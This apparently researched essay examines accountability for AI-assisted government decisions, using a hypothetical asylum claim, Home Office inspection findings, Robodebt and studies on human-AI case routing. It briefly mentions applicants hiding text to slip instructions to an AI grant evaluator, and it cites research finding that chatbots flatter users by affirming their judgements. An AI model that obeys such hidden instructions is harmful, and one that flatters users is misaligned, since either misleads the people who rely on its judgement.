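Miriam can appeal if the Home Office refuses her, and the department also answers to Parliament and the borders inspectorate for how it handles asylum claims in general. None of these bodies can look up whether caseworkers believed the right people, so they have to judge the department by something other than its results, and officials adapt to whatever standard is used.

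### What it takes to give an account

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, such as an official or an agency, has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a manager, a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal. An ombudsman, for example, often can't punish anyone but can expose a failure so that Parliament puts pressure on the minister. Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. By this definition, an agency that publishes its software's instructions has been transparent but has not yet accounted to anyone.

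Some of these steps still work without outcome data. The Home Office can tell Parliament how it trains caseworkers and what reasons they give for their decisions, and MPs can ask why refusals have risen. Passing judgement is harder. If the minister replies that caseworkers have become better at spotting false claims, MPs have no recorded results to check this against. They may still disagree, but it is hard to justify consequences for an agency when nobody can show that it did badly.

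An agency can also face no consequences when the facts are plain. In 2021 the borders inspectorate recommended that the Home Office publish a service standard for asylum claims. The department accepted the recommendation, but Tuckett found it still open almost five years later. In an earlier inspection of asylum casework, Neal (2024) describes a pattern of the Home Office accepting the inspectorate's recommendations and not carrying them out. An inspectorate that can only recommend depends on ministers or Parliament to make the agency act.

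### Agencies that nobody could measure before AI

In *Bureaucracy: What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether their managers can observe outputs (the work staff do each day) and outcomes (what changes in the world as a result).

| Type of agency | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
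| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | Police patrols, schools |

An asylum office is mostly a procedural agency, because managers can read Miriam's transcript and decision letter but can't see what would have happened to her at home. It is also partly a coping agency, because nobody can watch a caseworker weigh the evidence. AI could make the caseworker's work easier or harder to observe. Software can log every page a caseworker opens, which managers could not see before. But if a language model drafts the letter, careful reasoning in it is no longer good evidence that the caseworker reasoned carefully.

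Wilson's scheme was influential for decades before anyone measured it systematically. *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy* (Resh and Cho, 2019) coded more than 20,000 objectives of American federal agencies by whether an agency could achieve the result alone. It found that political appointments lowered performance in production and craft agencies, as Wilson had predicted. This suggests that the visibility of results affects how an agency should be run, but it doesn't show how to hold a procedural agency to account.

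A company that can't tell whether a product works can stop selling it. Wilson pointed out that public agencies have to serve goals they did not choose, so the Home Office must keep deciding asylum claims even if it finds the decisions hard to assess.

### How targets drift towards what officials can count

*Goal displacement* (Bohte and Meier, 2000) argues that people often judge public agencies by countable outputs, such as the number of inspections, because the agencies' effect on society is so hard to judge. Staff then have a reason to produce more of whatever is counted, even when it does little for the agency's purpose.

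Britain's asylum backlog is a well-documented example. It grew from 27,000 applications in 2018 to 132,000 in 2022, according to *The UK's asylum backlog* (Cuibus, Walsh and Sumption, 2024). In December 2022, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised to clear the "legacy" claims, those made before 28 June that year, by the end of 2023. The Home Office hired more caseworkers and processed 96% of the legacy claims in 2023.

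But a claim could leave the backlog without anyone deciding whether the claimant needed protection. Officials could treat it as withdrawn if, for example, the claimant had not returned a questionnaire, and the department counted withdrawals as outcomes. Neal found that withdrawals made up 22% of all decisions between June 2022 and the inspection, and that only one of these withdrawals had gone through a formal quality check. The first version of the questionnaire was on paper, in English only, with 20 days to reply. Lawyers and charities gave the inspectors examples of people who lost their claims for not returning a form they had never received. Electronic Immigration Network reports an estimate that withdrawals or pauses made up 31% of asylum decisions in 2023, compared with 16% in 2021.

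BBC News' *Rishi Sunak rebuked by stats watchdog over asylum backlog claim* reports that 4,537 legacy claims still had no decision when Sunak announced that the backlog had been cleared. The UK Statistics Authority, which polices the government's use of figures, said most people would take "cleared" to mean that no cases were left. It accepted that there might be a good case for leaving out the hardest claims, but said the government had not made this argument when it set the target.

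Many withdrawals were probably proper, since some claimants leave the country or give up. The Home Office's *Response to an inspection of asylum casework* (2024) says the department sped up processing while maintaining the integrity of the system. But with only one quality check, the department could not have known how many withdrawals were proper. Its figures improved with every withdrawal, whether or not the person needed protection, so the target rewarded wrongful withdrawals even if no official intended any.

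Staff thought the emphasis on numbers continued. In a 2025 survey by the inspectorate, 84% of 252 asylum decision-makers said that senior managers prioritised quantity, and 2% said quality. That July, managers raised productivity targets although none of the main decision-making units was meeting its quality target. The work may also have been slower than it appeared, because more interviews led to a further interview. The share was almost 18% between October 2024 and June 2025, when interviews had a time limit, compared with 2% in the 2021 inspection, before there was a limit.

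AI tools fit easily into a system like this. The Home Office could measure the 23 minutes that a summary saved, but it could not count the explanations that caseworkers overlooked because of the summary.

### Answering for results or for reasons

People can be held accountable for how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they reached it (process accountability). A surgeon can answer for both, but Miriam's caseworker can mostly answer only for the process, for instance by showing that she read the whole transcript and considered the explanation about the calendar.

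In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, students played managers who had backed a product and then learned that it was doing badly. Those who expected to answer for how they made their decisions put less additional money into the product than those who expected to answer for the results. One explanation is that people who expect to answer for results try to prove their first choice right.

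Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on how accountability affects people's thinking in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). People thought most carefully and self-critically when they knew, before forming a view, that they would have to justify their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. If they knew the audience's views, they tended to move towards them. If they learned that they would have to justify themselves only after committing to a view, they concentrated on defending it.

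A caseworker in an asylum office who knows that her manager distrusts claimants has a reason to lean towards refusal. These findings suggest that the office should instead tell her in advance that a randomly chosen reviewer may question her about any file. The reviewer should question her about grants as well as refusals, or she will learn to justify only refusals.

A larger experiment favours outcome accountability. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither (*Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, 2017). Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, though those who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge. Forecasters could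 learn from their mistakes because they found out whether the events they forecast had happened. Asylum caseworkers get no such feedback, so process accountability is the best option available for them. However, the evidence that process accountability improves judgement comes largely from tasks in which researchers knew the right answer, and it may not carry over fully to deciding what counts as persecution.

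Critics often object that process rules encourage box-ticking. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that organisations under audit reshape their work to leave evidence that auditors can check, which may do little to improve the work. If a form has a box for whether the claimant had a chance to explain any inconsistencies, Miriam's caseworker could truthfully tick "yes" without having thought about the explanation. Language models make box-ticking easier because they can write a plausible paragraph under every required heading.

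Something similar happens when governments buy AI. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed copies of a 23-question form that vendors use to describe their systems to American state and local governments, and on interviews with 19 vendors and officials. The answers often lacked the detail about design and testing that a buyer would need, partly because many vendors treated the form as marketing. The coalition of governments behind the form mainly checked whether vendors had completed it. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful for starting a conversation in which officials can ask harder questions.

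Conversation is also the best protection against box-ticking in casework. A reviewer could read Miriam's transcript before the decision letter, write down the strongest point in her favour, and then check whether the letter addresses it. The caseworker can't prepare by filling in a template, because she doesn't know which point the reviewer will choose. Such reviews take far longer than checking a form, so an agency could review only a sample of cases this way. Two reviewers may also disagree about which point is strongest.

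### Appeals as feedback

Appeals put cases before an independent judge, which internal checks do not, but only some claimants appeal. Suppose the Home Office refuses 1,000 people, 300 of them appeal and 108 succeed. The success rate is 36%, but nobody knows what the tribunal would have done with the other 700, which is the same selective labels problem found in bail records. Across all 1,000 refusals, the tribunal could have overturned anywhere from 108 (10.8%), if it would have upheld the other 700, to 808 (80.8%), if it would have overturned them all.

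The true figure could be higher or lower than 36%. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the refusals that weren't appealed are more often correct. But some people with strong cases don't appeal because they have no lawyer, miss the deadline or can't face telling their story again.

A random sample would narrow the range. The department could pick 100 of the 700 unchallenged refusals at random and send them to tribunal judges for a fresh decision, with a lawyer for each claimant. If the judges overturned 20, the best estimate is that they would overturn 140 of the 700. Adding the 108 successful appeals makes 248, or 24.8% of all refusals. Allowing for sampling error, the figure is probably between 20% and 30%. If the department sampled 400 refusals and the judges again overturned a fifth, the range would be about 23% to 27%. The department would also have to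 grant protection to the people whose refusals the judges overturned, and those not sampled could fairly ask why they had no review.

The sample should include grants, since a claimant who gets asylum has no reason to appeal. A caseworker who granted every claim would therefore never have a decision overturned at the tribunal.

Even a perfect sample would measure only how often judges disagree with caseworkers. Suppose two judges separately review the same 100 refusals. Each overturns 20, but they agree on only eight of these. Either judge alone would give an overturn rate of 20%, but 32 claimants would win before at least one judge, and for 24 of them the result would depend on who reviewed the file. The agency could not say which refusals were mistaken, though it would know that the eight both judges overturned deserve a close look.

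The Home Office's own checks have the same limit, because they rely on one official's opinion of another's decision. The department samples about 2% of decisions. Reviewers give the lowest score to decisions that contain a serious error and have an outcome they consider "probably wrong", and to some failures on matters such as safeguarding. In the year to October 2025, 6% of the sampled decisions got this score.

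A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the caseworker made a mistake, because British judges can consider evidence that was not available at the time of the refusal. An agency therefore learns more from the reasons for its defeats than from the number of them. If a judge allows Miriam's appeal because the refusal letter ignored the calendar, the caseworker made a mistake by any standard. If the judge found the same explanation more convincing than the caseworker did, the two simply disagreed. A hundred such disagreements might still show that the office is stricter than the tribunal, which the office should know.

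In Britain, little of this reaches the people who made the decisions. Tuckett found that caseworkers got no regular feedback from tribunal hearings. The Home Office had been unable to send its decision-making units data on appeal results since it moved to a new computer system. New appeals meanwhile rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to more than 29,000 the following year.

An agency can also keep its worst decisions out of the tribunal's figures. A Home Office unit reviews some refusals before the hearing and can withdraw them. Of those it withdrew in 2024, 74% were incorrect or partly flawed. Correcting such refusals early is right and spares the claimant a hearing. But anyone who judged the department by its success rate at the tribunal would miss them, so the department should publish withdrawals alongside appeal results.

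### The records a forum needs

A tribunal or auditor can question a decision properly only if it can find out how the agency reached it. For an AI-assisted refusal of Miriam's claim, it needs the transcript as it stood on the day, everything the AI wrote about it, the model version and its instructions. It also needs the caseworker's reasons, a note of what she changed in the AI's text and, ideally, the view she formed before seeing that text. The agency should also record who chose the tool's settings, since the caseworker can't explain choices she didn't make.

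The agency has to save the AI's output because it may not be able to reproduce that output later, as the war crimes experiment showed. With the full record, an auditor could also run Miriam's file again without the explanation about the calendar. If the recommendation came out the same in fifty runs with the explanation and fifty without it, the explanation probably had little effect on the AI.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to reveal tampering with part of such a record. When a researcher applies for a grant, the agency computes a hash of the application, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then strips out hidden text, which an applicant might use to slip instructions to the AI, records anything suspicious, and computes a hash of the cleaned version. The model runs in a sealed part of the computer's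 processor, which signs a timestamped statement recording the model, scoring rules, input and result. An appeal board could confirm that nobody had swapped the model or changed the score afterwards.

Bicakci notes that this does not show that the evaluation was fair or scientifically correct. The design also keeps the scoring rules secret from applicants, so that they can't write for the machine instead of for scientific merit. Secrecy is harder to defend in asylum cases, where Miriam may want to argue that the rules themselves are wrong. An auditor who confirms that the tool used the approved rules does not address whether those rules are right.

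Even simple records, such as a note explaining a decision, are often missing. Tuckett's inspectors looked at 102 asylum cases and found that officials had used a streamlined process in 11, although the Home Office had told the inspectors it was not using any such process. Many of the 11 had no note explaining the decision. The Home Office replied that it had recorded the reasons for streamlined grants elsewhere in its system, and that it has since stopped using the process.

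No official log covers tools that staff use without permission. The inspectors found evidence that people had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in asylum interviews and decision letters, which the Home Office does not allow. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved with AI in British public services and heard that council staff were secretly putting internal case notes into public chatbots. An agency with a complete record of its approved tool may therefore still not know which decisions AI influenced.

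### Where the blame goes

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning system can predict everything it will do after training. If the system then harms someone, it seems unfair to blame either of them, and blaming the machine makes no sense.

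The gap is narrower for a government agency than this suggests. People chose to use the tool, decided how much testing was enough and kept it running after complaints. They can answer for those choices even if they did not control each output and perhaps could not have foreseen that the tool would misread Miriam's calendar. Accountability in Bovens's sense also doesn't require guilt, since a minister can have a duty to explain and repair a failure that was not their fault.

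A more ordinary difficulty is finding out who is responsible in a large organisation, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Tuckett's inspectors could not establish who was responsible for the quality of asylum decisions, or who that person answered to, and suggested putting a senior civil servant in charge of quality. When an agency uses AI, the people who might be responsible also include the vendor, the model developer and whoever wrote the prompt.

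Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but operators thought it had closed because of a light in the control room, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators. The Detroit detective disciplined after a false facial recognition match was in a similar position.

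Blame for contested decisions is likely to be lopsided as well as misplaced. If a caseworker lets someone stay who then commits a violent crime, newspapers will ask who approved the claim, but if she refuses someone who then goes to prison abroad, probably nobody in Britain will hear of it. A caseworker who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to accept an AI's advice to refuse and to be wary of its advice to grant, even if both are equally well supported. Child protection has a similar imbalance, since a child's death at home attracts far more attention than an unnecessary removal.

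An agency can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who answers for what. The caseworker can answer for whether she read the file and dealt with Miriam's explanation. Her manager should answer for how much time she was given, and the official who approved the tool should answer for how it treats conflicting dates. If the caseworker had five minutes for a 50-page transcript, an inquiry should start with the manager.

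### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long an agency can persist in an error even when it is easy to prove. From 2015, the government used tax records to look for welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office had only annual figures, so the system often divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

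Averaging annual income across fortnights gives wrong answers for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a student earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. The student's annual income of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The system would apply that average to each fortnight on benefits, when the student actually earned nothing, and issue a demand for repayment. The student would then have to prove the figure wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

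The scheme raised about 1.7 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission reported that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averaging had no legal basis. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against averaged debts in several cases. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government complied with each one rather than appeal to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public and harder to ignore. The government gave up averaging only in November 2019, when it conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that her debt was unlawful.

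In Bovens's terms, people had the information to show that the agency was wrong, and a forum had passed judgement, but for years the consequences were limited to individual cases. Measurable results therefore do not guarantee accountability. They did give the scheme's opponents an argument that the government could not answer in court, because anyone could check the arithmetic and a payslip could show that a particular debt was false.

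Suppose the designers of an asylum tool made a comparable mistake and had it treat any conflict between dates as a sign of lying. Miriam has no payslip to prove the tool wrong. If she won her appeal, the Home Office could accept the ruling, say that one judge had weighed one file differently, and keep using the tool. A thousand successful appeals would be harder to dismiss, but officials could still say that the tribunal was too generous.

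A court could stop the tool sooner if its instructions broke the law, for instance by making no allowance for trauma. Lawyers can prove a legal error like that without knowing who told the truth. But if the instructions were lawful and still gave dates too much weight, no single event would reveal the problem. Caseworkers would be unlikely to notice, because staff turnover is high and many would never have worked without the tool. The Home Office would have a better chance of noticing if it had started sending random samples of cases to fresh review before it introduced the tool. Officials would then have to explain any sharp rise in the share of refusals that judges overturned, although the rise would not prove that the tool was wrong.

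## How can individual cases be divided between AI and people?

If an asylum office gives every file five minutes of a caseworker's attention, no claimant gets a careful decision. The office could instead let AI decide some cases so that caseworkers have enough time for the rest. Where the law requires a person to be involved in every case, it could use the same selection method to choose which files get an hour and which get a quick check. Either way, the office needs a method for choosing cases and a procedure for the people who decide them.

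### Learning to defer

Computer scientists call the standard method learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together. A classifier, h, answers cases, and a rejector, r, decides who should answer each one. If x is the file, y the right answer and m the expert's answer, training minimises the expected loss of the whole system:

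L(h, r) = E[ loss(h(x), y) if r(x) = 0, or loss(m, y) if r(x) = 1 ]

When every error counts equally, the best policy is to defer to the expert if the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that kind of case. Suppose a model is right about 85% of scans of a certain type and a radiologist about 90%. The expected loss is 0.15 for the model and 0.10 for the radiologist, so the scan goes to the radiologist. If the radiologist's time adds a loss of 0.10, equal to a tenth of an error, the radiologist's total rises to 0.20 and the scan goes to the model. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier concentrate on cases the expert handles badly. Later versions, such as those in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), choose among several experts with different costs.

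All this requires training examples that include y. Miriam's file has x, and it has m once a caseworker has decided, but it has no y. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that deferral methods don't apply directly when outcomes are missing, because nobody can assess the accuracy of either the person or the machine on the unlabelled cases.

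An office might treat a second caseworker's decision as the correct answer and assign each claim to whichever matches it more often, the model or the first caseworker. Suppose 60% of caseworkers would grant a claim. A model that always predicts the majority decision matches the second caseworker 60% of the time, while the first caseworker does so only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The model has the higher match rate whenever caseworkers disagree but are not evenly split, unless they share information that it lacks. The office would therefore assign almost every disputed claim to the model, although those are the claims on which human judgement seems most needed.

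### Routing by predicted disagreement

One way to divide cases is to predict how much experts would disagree about each one and send the most disputed cases to experts. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues did this in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018), using photographs of the eye that several doctors had graded for diabetic damage. For a decision with two options, the chance that two experts disagree is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share who choose the first option. This chance is 48% for a 60–40 split and about 10% for a 95–5 split.

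Raghu and colleagues found that predicting disagreement directly works better than predicting the diagnosis and treating an uncertain prediction as a sign of disagreement. The doctors had seen medical histories as well as photographs. If two patients have identical photographs, but their histories lead every doctor to call one ill and the other healthy, a model that sees only the photographs will predict a 50–50 diagnosis for both, even though the doctors agree about each patient. The direct method ranked a disputed photograph above an undisputed one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An asylum office could train a similar model, but it would first have to pay several caseworkers to decide each of a large number of files.

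It would be cheaper to ask an AI how confident it is and send people the uncertain cases. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested this on 142,658 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. On the same kind of ranking test, the confidence of a cheap commercial model scored 46%, no better than guessing. The model was often most confident about sarcastic or coded comments that divided the raters. Measuring its uncertainty about each of six aspects of toxicity, such as threats and insults, raised the score to 75%, but the score fell to 52% on hate-speech posts from another platform. An office would therefore have to test its questions against disagreements among its own caseworkers.

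Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave five copies of a model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and had each decide whether to remove a post. They compared the copies' written reasons as well as their votes. Similar reasons with different verdicts might indicate a conflict of values, while different readings of the post might indicate missing context. In an asylum office, cases with a conflict of values could go to senior caseworkers, and cases with missing context could go back to the claimant with a question. On 1,000 posts, this method scored 72% at finding those that most divided people, compared with 66% for counting votes. They warn that the method can't establish why people disagree, since the cause may be careless rating, and they did not test it with professional moderators. People also disagreed a good deal about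 the 41 posts on which the copies agreed for similar reasons, so agreement among AI systems is weak evidence that a case is easy.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system may carry on even when it detects high uncertainty, unless its designers have built in a way to pass the case to a person. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test for content moderation models, used a simple handover rule to prepare its data. Four models voted on each case, which became a candidate for audit if the vote was unanimous and went to an expert if it was split.

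### A thousand files and 200 reviews

Suppose an office has 1,000 files and enough caseworkers to review 200 properly. In 250 of the files, at least three in ten caseworkers would disagree with the majority. For each file, the office predicts the chance that two caseworkers would disagree. It sends the file to caseworkers if that chance is above a threshold and lets the AI decide the rest.

| Threshold | Files sent to people | Disputed files among them | Disputed files left to the AI | Other files sent to people |
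|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 100 | 85 | 165 | 15 |
| 40% | 200 | 140 | 110 | 60 |
| 30% | 400 | 210 | 40 | 190 |

The 40% threshold fits the office's capacity but leaves 110 disputed files to the AI. If the AI refuses 70 of them and grants 40, the 70 refused claimants are harmed most, because each would have had at least a 30% chance of protection from a caseworker. If any of the 40 grants were unwise, the public is harmed. The 60 less disputed files that people review use staff time and take places that other claimants needed more. At the 30% threshold, the AI decides fewer disputed files, but each reviewed file gets half as much time, so claimants suffer from hurried reviews. An office that worries most about wrongful refusals could set a lower threshold for files the AI would refuse and a higher one for files it would grant.

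No threshold flags a file on which nearly all caseworkers agree but are wrong. That error harms the claimant too, and nobody at the office will notice it. Reserving 20 of the 200 review places for files chosen at random from the rest would give reviewers some chance of noticing such errors, if they are willing to question the usual answer.

Choosing files for review by expected cost can give a different selection. In Yadav's formulas, adapted to asylum, p is the share of caseworkers who would grant a claim. The expected cost of refusing is p times the cost of a wrongful refusal, the expected cost of granting is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful grant, and review has a fixed cost. With the values from Yadav's main test, a wrongful refusal costs 5, a wrongful grant 1 and a review 0.5. Without review, the AI should grant whenever p is above 1/(5 + 1), or about 17%. Review is worthwhile only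 if p is between 10% and 50%, and is most valuable at about 17%. Reviewing a file on which caseworkers are evenly split gains nothing, because granting it also has an expected cost of 0.5.

Yadav found the same conflict in the data on comments. The signal that was best at finding disputed comments was hardly better than random selection at reducing costs. An office therefore has to decide whether human reviewers should settle disputed questions or prevent serious mistakes. It also has to justify the 5 and the 1, which are moral judgements. Yadav notes that when raters split evenly on a contested question, they disagree over values, so the split should not be read as a 50% chance of error.

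### Learning from experts who agree

Some researchers use agreement among experts to replace the missing labels. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) train a model to predict what experts decide. When it predicts one decision with at least 95% probability, they check whether that prediction depends on only one or two experts by giving each expert's past decisions slightly more weight. If it doesn't, they use the experts' decision as the label. For all other cases, they use the recorded outcome.

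One study compared two ways of training a model, using 46,544 calls to Allegheny County's child-protection hotline from before the county introduced its risk tool. A model trained only on whether children went into care gave low priority to many families whom investigators later found to need services. Adding hotline workers' consistent decisions to the training moved more of these families up the list, without making the model much worse at predicting which children went into care.

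Another version reverses routing by disagreement. People keep the cases they decide consistently, and the AI specialises in the rest. This makes sense when the AI can learn from recorded outcomes in cases where people are unsure. In asylum, the AI would get the disputed files but have no outcomes to learn from.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right, and there is no way to test this assumption with the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated cases where it was false, using emergency patients, some of whom needed priority care. A model trained on recorded outcomes scored about 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When half of the simulated experts turned away every woman, the combined method still scored 0.82 because the experts disagreed. When all of the experts turned away every woman, the method learned their bias and scored 0.60. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking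 whether adding the experts' decisions sharply changes how often the model selects each group, though a change may also mean that the experts have corrected an old bias.

The test that officials applied to gay claimants before *HJ (Iran)* was a shared error of this kind. If they had applied it consistently, this method would have recorded their refusals as correct answers.

### Giving AI the facts and people the judgement

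For the cases that people keep, an office could have the AI answer factual questions and leave the evaluation to the caseworker. In Miriam's case, the AI could find every date in both transcripts, work out whether a calendar conversion could turn March into May, and collect reports about raids on unregistered churches. The caseworker would decide whether she believes Miriam and whether the treatment amounts to persecution.

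This division fits the evidence that people can catch factual errors when they have the source in front of them. As with the Home Office's summaries, it may save little time unless each answer comes with a page reference. The EDPS is sceptical of such divisions in general. It describes the "MABA-MABA trap" ("men are better at, machines are better at"), the assumption that machines will handle structured tasks, people will handle nuance and the two will fit together. Boeing designed the 737 MAX on a similar assumption, with software adjusting the aircraft's stabiliser and pilots dealing with anything unusual. The pilots had too little training and information to override the software in an emergency, and two aircraft crashed.

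The main objection in casework is that choosing which facts to report already involves judgement. If the office asks for every inconsistency in Miriam's account but not for the details that stayed the same, an accurate list will make her look dishonest. Facts also affect values. In Green and Chen's experiment, risk scores made people more cautious about lending. The office can reduce the first problem by publishing the list of factual questions and letting claimants' lawyers propose additions. The second is harder to prevent, because the caseworker has to read the facts before she can judge them.

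### Deciding before seeing the advice

To reduce automation bias, a caseworker could record a provisional view before she sees the AI's recommendation, and then keep or change it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this procedure in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's answers from the start, while the other saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

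The radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed their diagnoses and found the AI less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but the group that saw its answer from the start was only slightly more accurate than the group that decided first, because it also followed the AI's mistakes. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, so the experiment partly measured agreement with colleagues.

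Earlier findings are mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which reviews several experiments, reports that people are faster and more confident when they see the AI's advice first, but rely less on wrong advice when they decide first. It also reports that one comparison found no significant difference in accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues' two groups took about the same time, but in other research, methods that forced people to stop and think made the task take longer.

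The main objection is that people defend a view once they have recorded it. If Miriam's caseworker has written "refuse" and the AI then points to the page where Miriam explained the calendar, the caseworker may look for reasons to dismiss the explanation. An office could show the caseworker the AI's factual findings first and hold back only its recommendation. It could also require her to respond in writing to any evidence the AI cites that her first note did not mention.

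### Two decisions and a tie-breaker

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, their decision stands. If they disagree, a second person chooses between the two decisions. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a majority vote of three people on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and re-arrest. The hybrid method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

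A simple calculation reproduces the saving in human decisions. Suppose each person and the AI are independently right 80% of the time. The first person and the AI are both right in 64% of cases and disagree in 32%, and the second person settles 80% of the disagreements correctly. The final decision is therefore right in 89.6% of cases, the same as when three people vote. But the tree takes 1.32 human decisions per case on average, while three people who vote in turn and stop once two agree take 2.32. The accuracy gain shrinks when people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely if a developer trained the AI on the caseworkers' decisions.

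For contested decisions, where nobody can show that the AI's vote is right, the tree gives that vote a lot of power. Suppose 60% of caseworkers would grant a claim. If the AI refuses it, the claim succeeds only if both caseworkers favour it, which happens 36% of the time (0.6²). If the AI grants it, at least one caseworker has to agree, which happens 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). The AI's vote therefore changes the claimant's chances by 48 percentage points. A majority vote of three caseworkers would grant the claim 65% of the time.

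An office that considers wrongful refusals worse than wrongful grants could achieve the same 84% without AI by letting either of two caseworkers grant a claim. Such a file would take 1.4 decisions on average, since a second caseworker is needed only if the first refuses. The office would also have openly chosen the bias towards granting claims.

A tie-breaking vote also wastes the information in a disagreement. In Raghu and colleagues' study, doctors reached consensus diagnoses by grading each photograph alone, then discussing it in groups of three. Two caseworkers who disagree about Miriam could do the same. If one has missed the explanation about the calendar, a short conversation may end the dispute. If both have read everything and still disagree about what counts as persecution, a third caseworker's vote would decide Miriam's case but leave that question open for similar cases.

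### A case for each side

AI could also set out the best case for each answer without recommending either. *From Evidence to Decision* describes a similar shift from recommendations to "evaluative AI", which helps people weigh the evidence for and against their options. For Miriam, one side of the brief would list the calendar, the pastor's letter and the details that matched in both interviews. The other would list the missing arrest papers and the five-month delay before she claimed asylum. Each point would link to a page in the file.

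The caseworker has no recommendation to accept, so she has to reach a conclusion herself. The design also guards against a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. If a caseworker asks a chatbot whether Miriam's dates look suspicious, it may simply say that they do. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) cites research in which leading language models affirmed people's judgements 49% more often than other people did.

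However, the experiments in which people decided before or after seeing advice compared ways of presenting a recommendation, so they provide little evidence about briefs without one. A brief also takes longer to read than a recommendation, and longer still if the caseworker follows the links.

The main objection is that a brief can present both sides and still be unfair. The AI may write one side more persuasively, or make a weak case look respectable by giving it equal space. An office can test for this by giving caseworkers the same file with the two sides in a different order, or with briefs from different models, and checking whether their decisions change. In a formal debate between AI systems, unlike in a brief, each system also attacks the other's arguments.

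### Written reasons

Any of these procedures can end with the caseworker writing down her reasons for the decision. The experiments on accountability suggest that this helps most if she knows beforehand that someone may question her reasons, but these experiments are only indirect evidence about casework with AI.

However, people can write reasons that had nothing to do with their decision, as the judges in the war crimes experiment may have done when they left out sympathy. AI makes this easier because it can draft a full letter from the single word "refuse". Before the caseworker sees any draft, an office could have her write a few sentences herself on the strongest point against her decision and why it did not persuade her. This might take ten minutes, much less than a full letter, and a reviewer could compare her answer with the transcript. It would make it harder to ignore the calendar,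 though it would not reveal a hidden motive.

### The people around the reviewer

These procedures treat the reviewer as someone who works alone. Banks argues that good oversight depends on professionals' relationships with each other, with the developers of the systems they use, and with the people their decisions affect. She draws on sociological research which found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through people's dealings with each other. She does not measure how much these relationships improve decisions about AI.

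She worries that a confident AI answer will replace a conversation with a colleague. The radiologists' experiment suggests that the order of steps can affect this. Among radiologists who disagreed with the AI, those who had recorded a diagnosis first were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion than those who had seen the AI's answer from the start. An office that has caseworkers record their own judgment first could therefore schedule regular meetings about difficult files instead of relying on caseworkers to ask for help.

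Managers affect whether a caseworker uses her formal authority. The EDPS notes that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. In asylum cases, a manager is unlikely ever to learn that the system was right, but can still treat every override as a delay or a mistake. In another example from the EDPS, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower results than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

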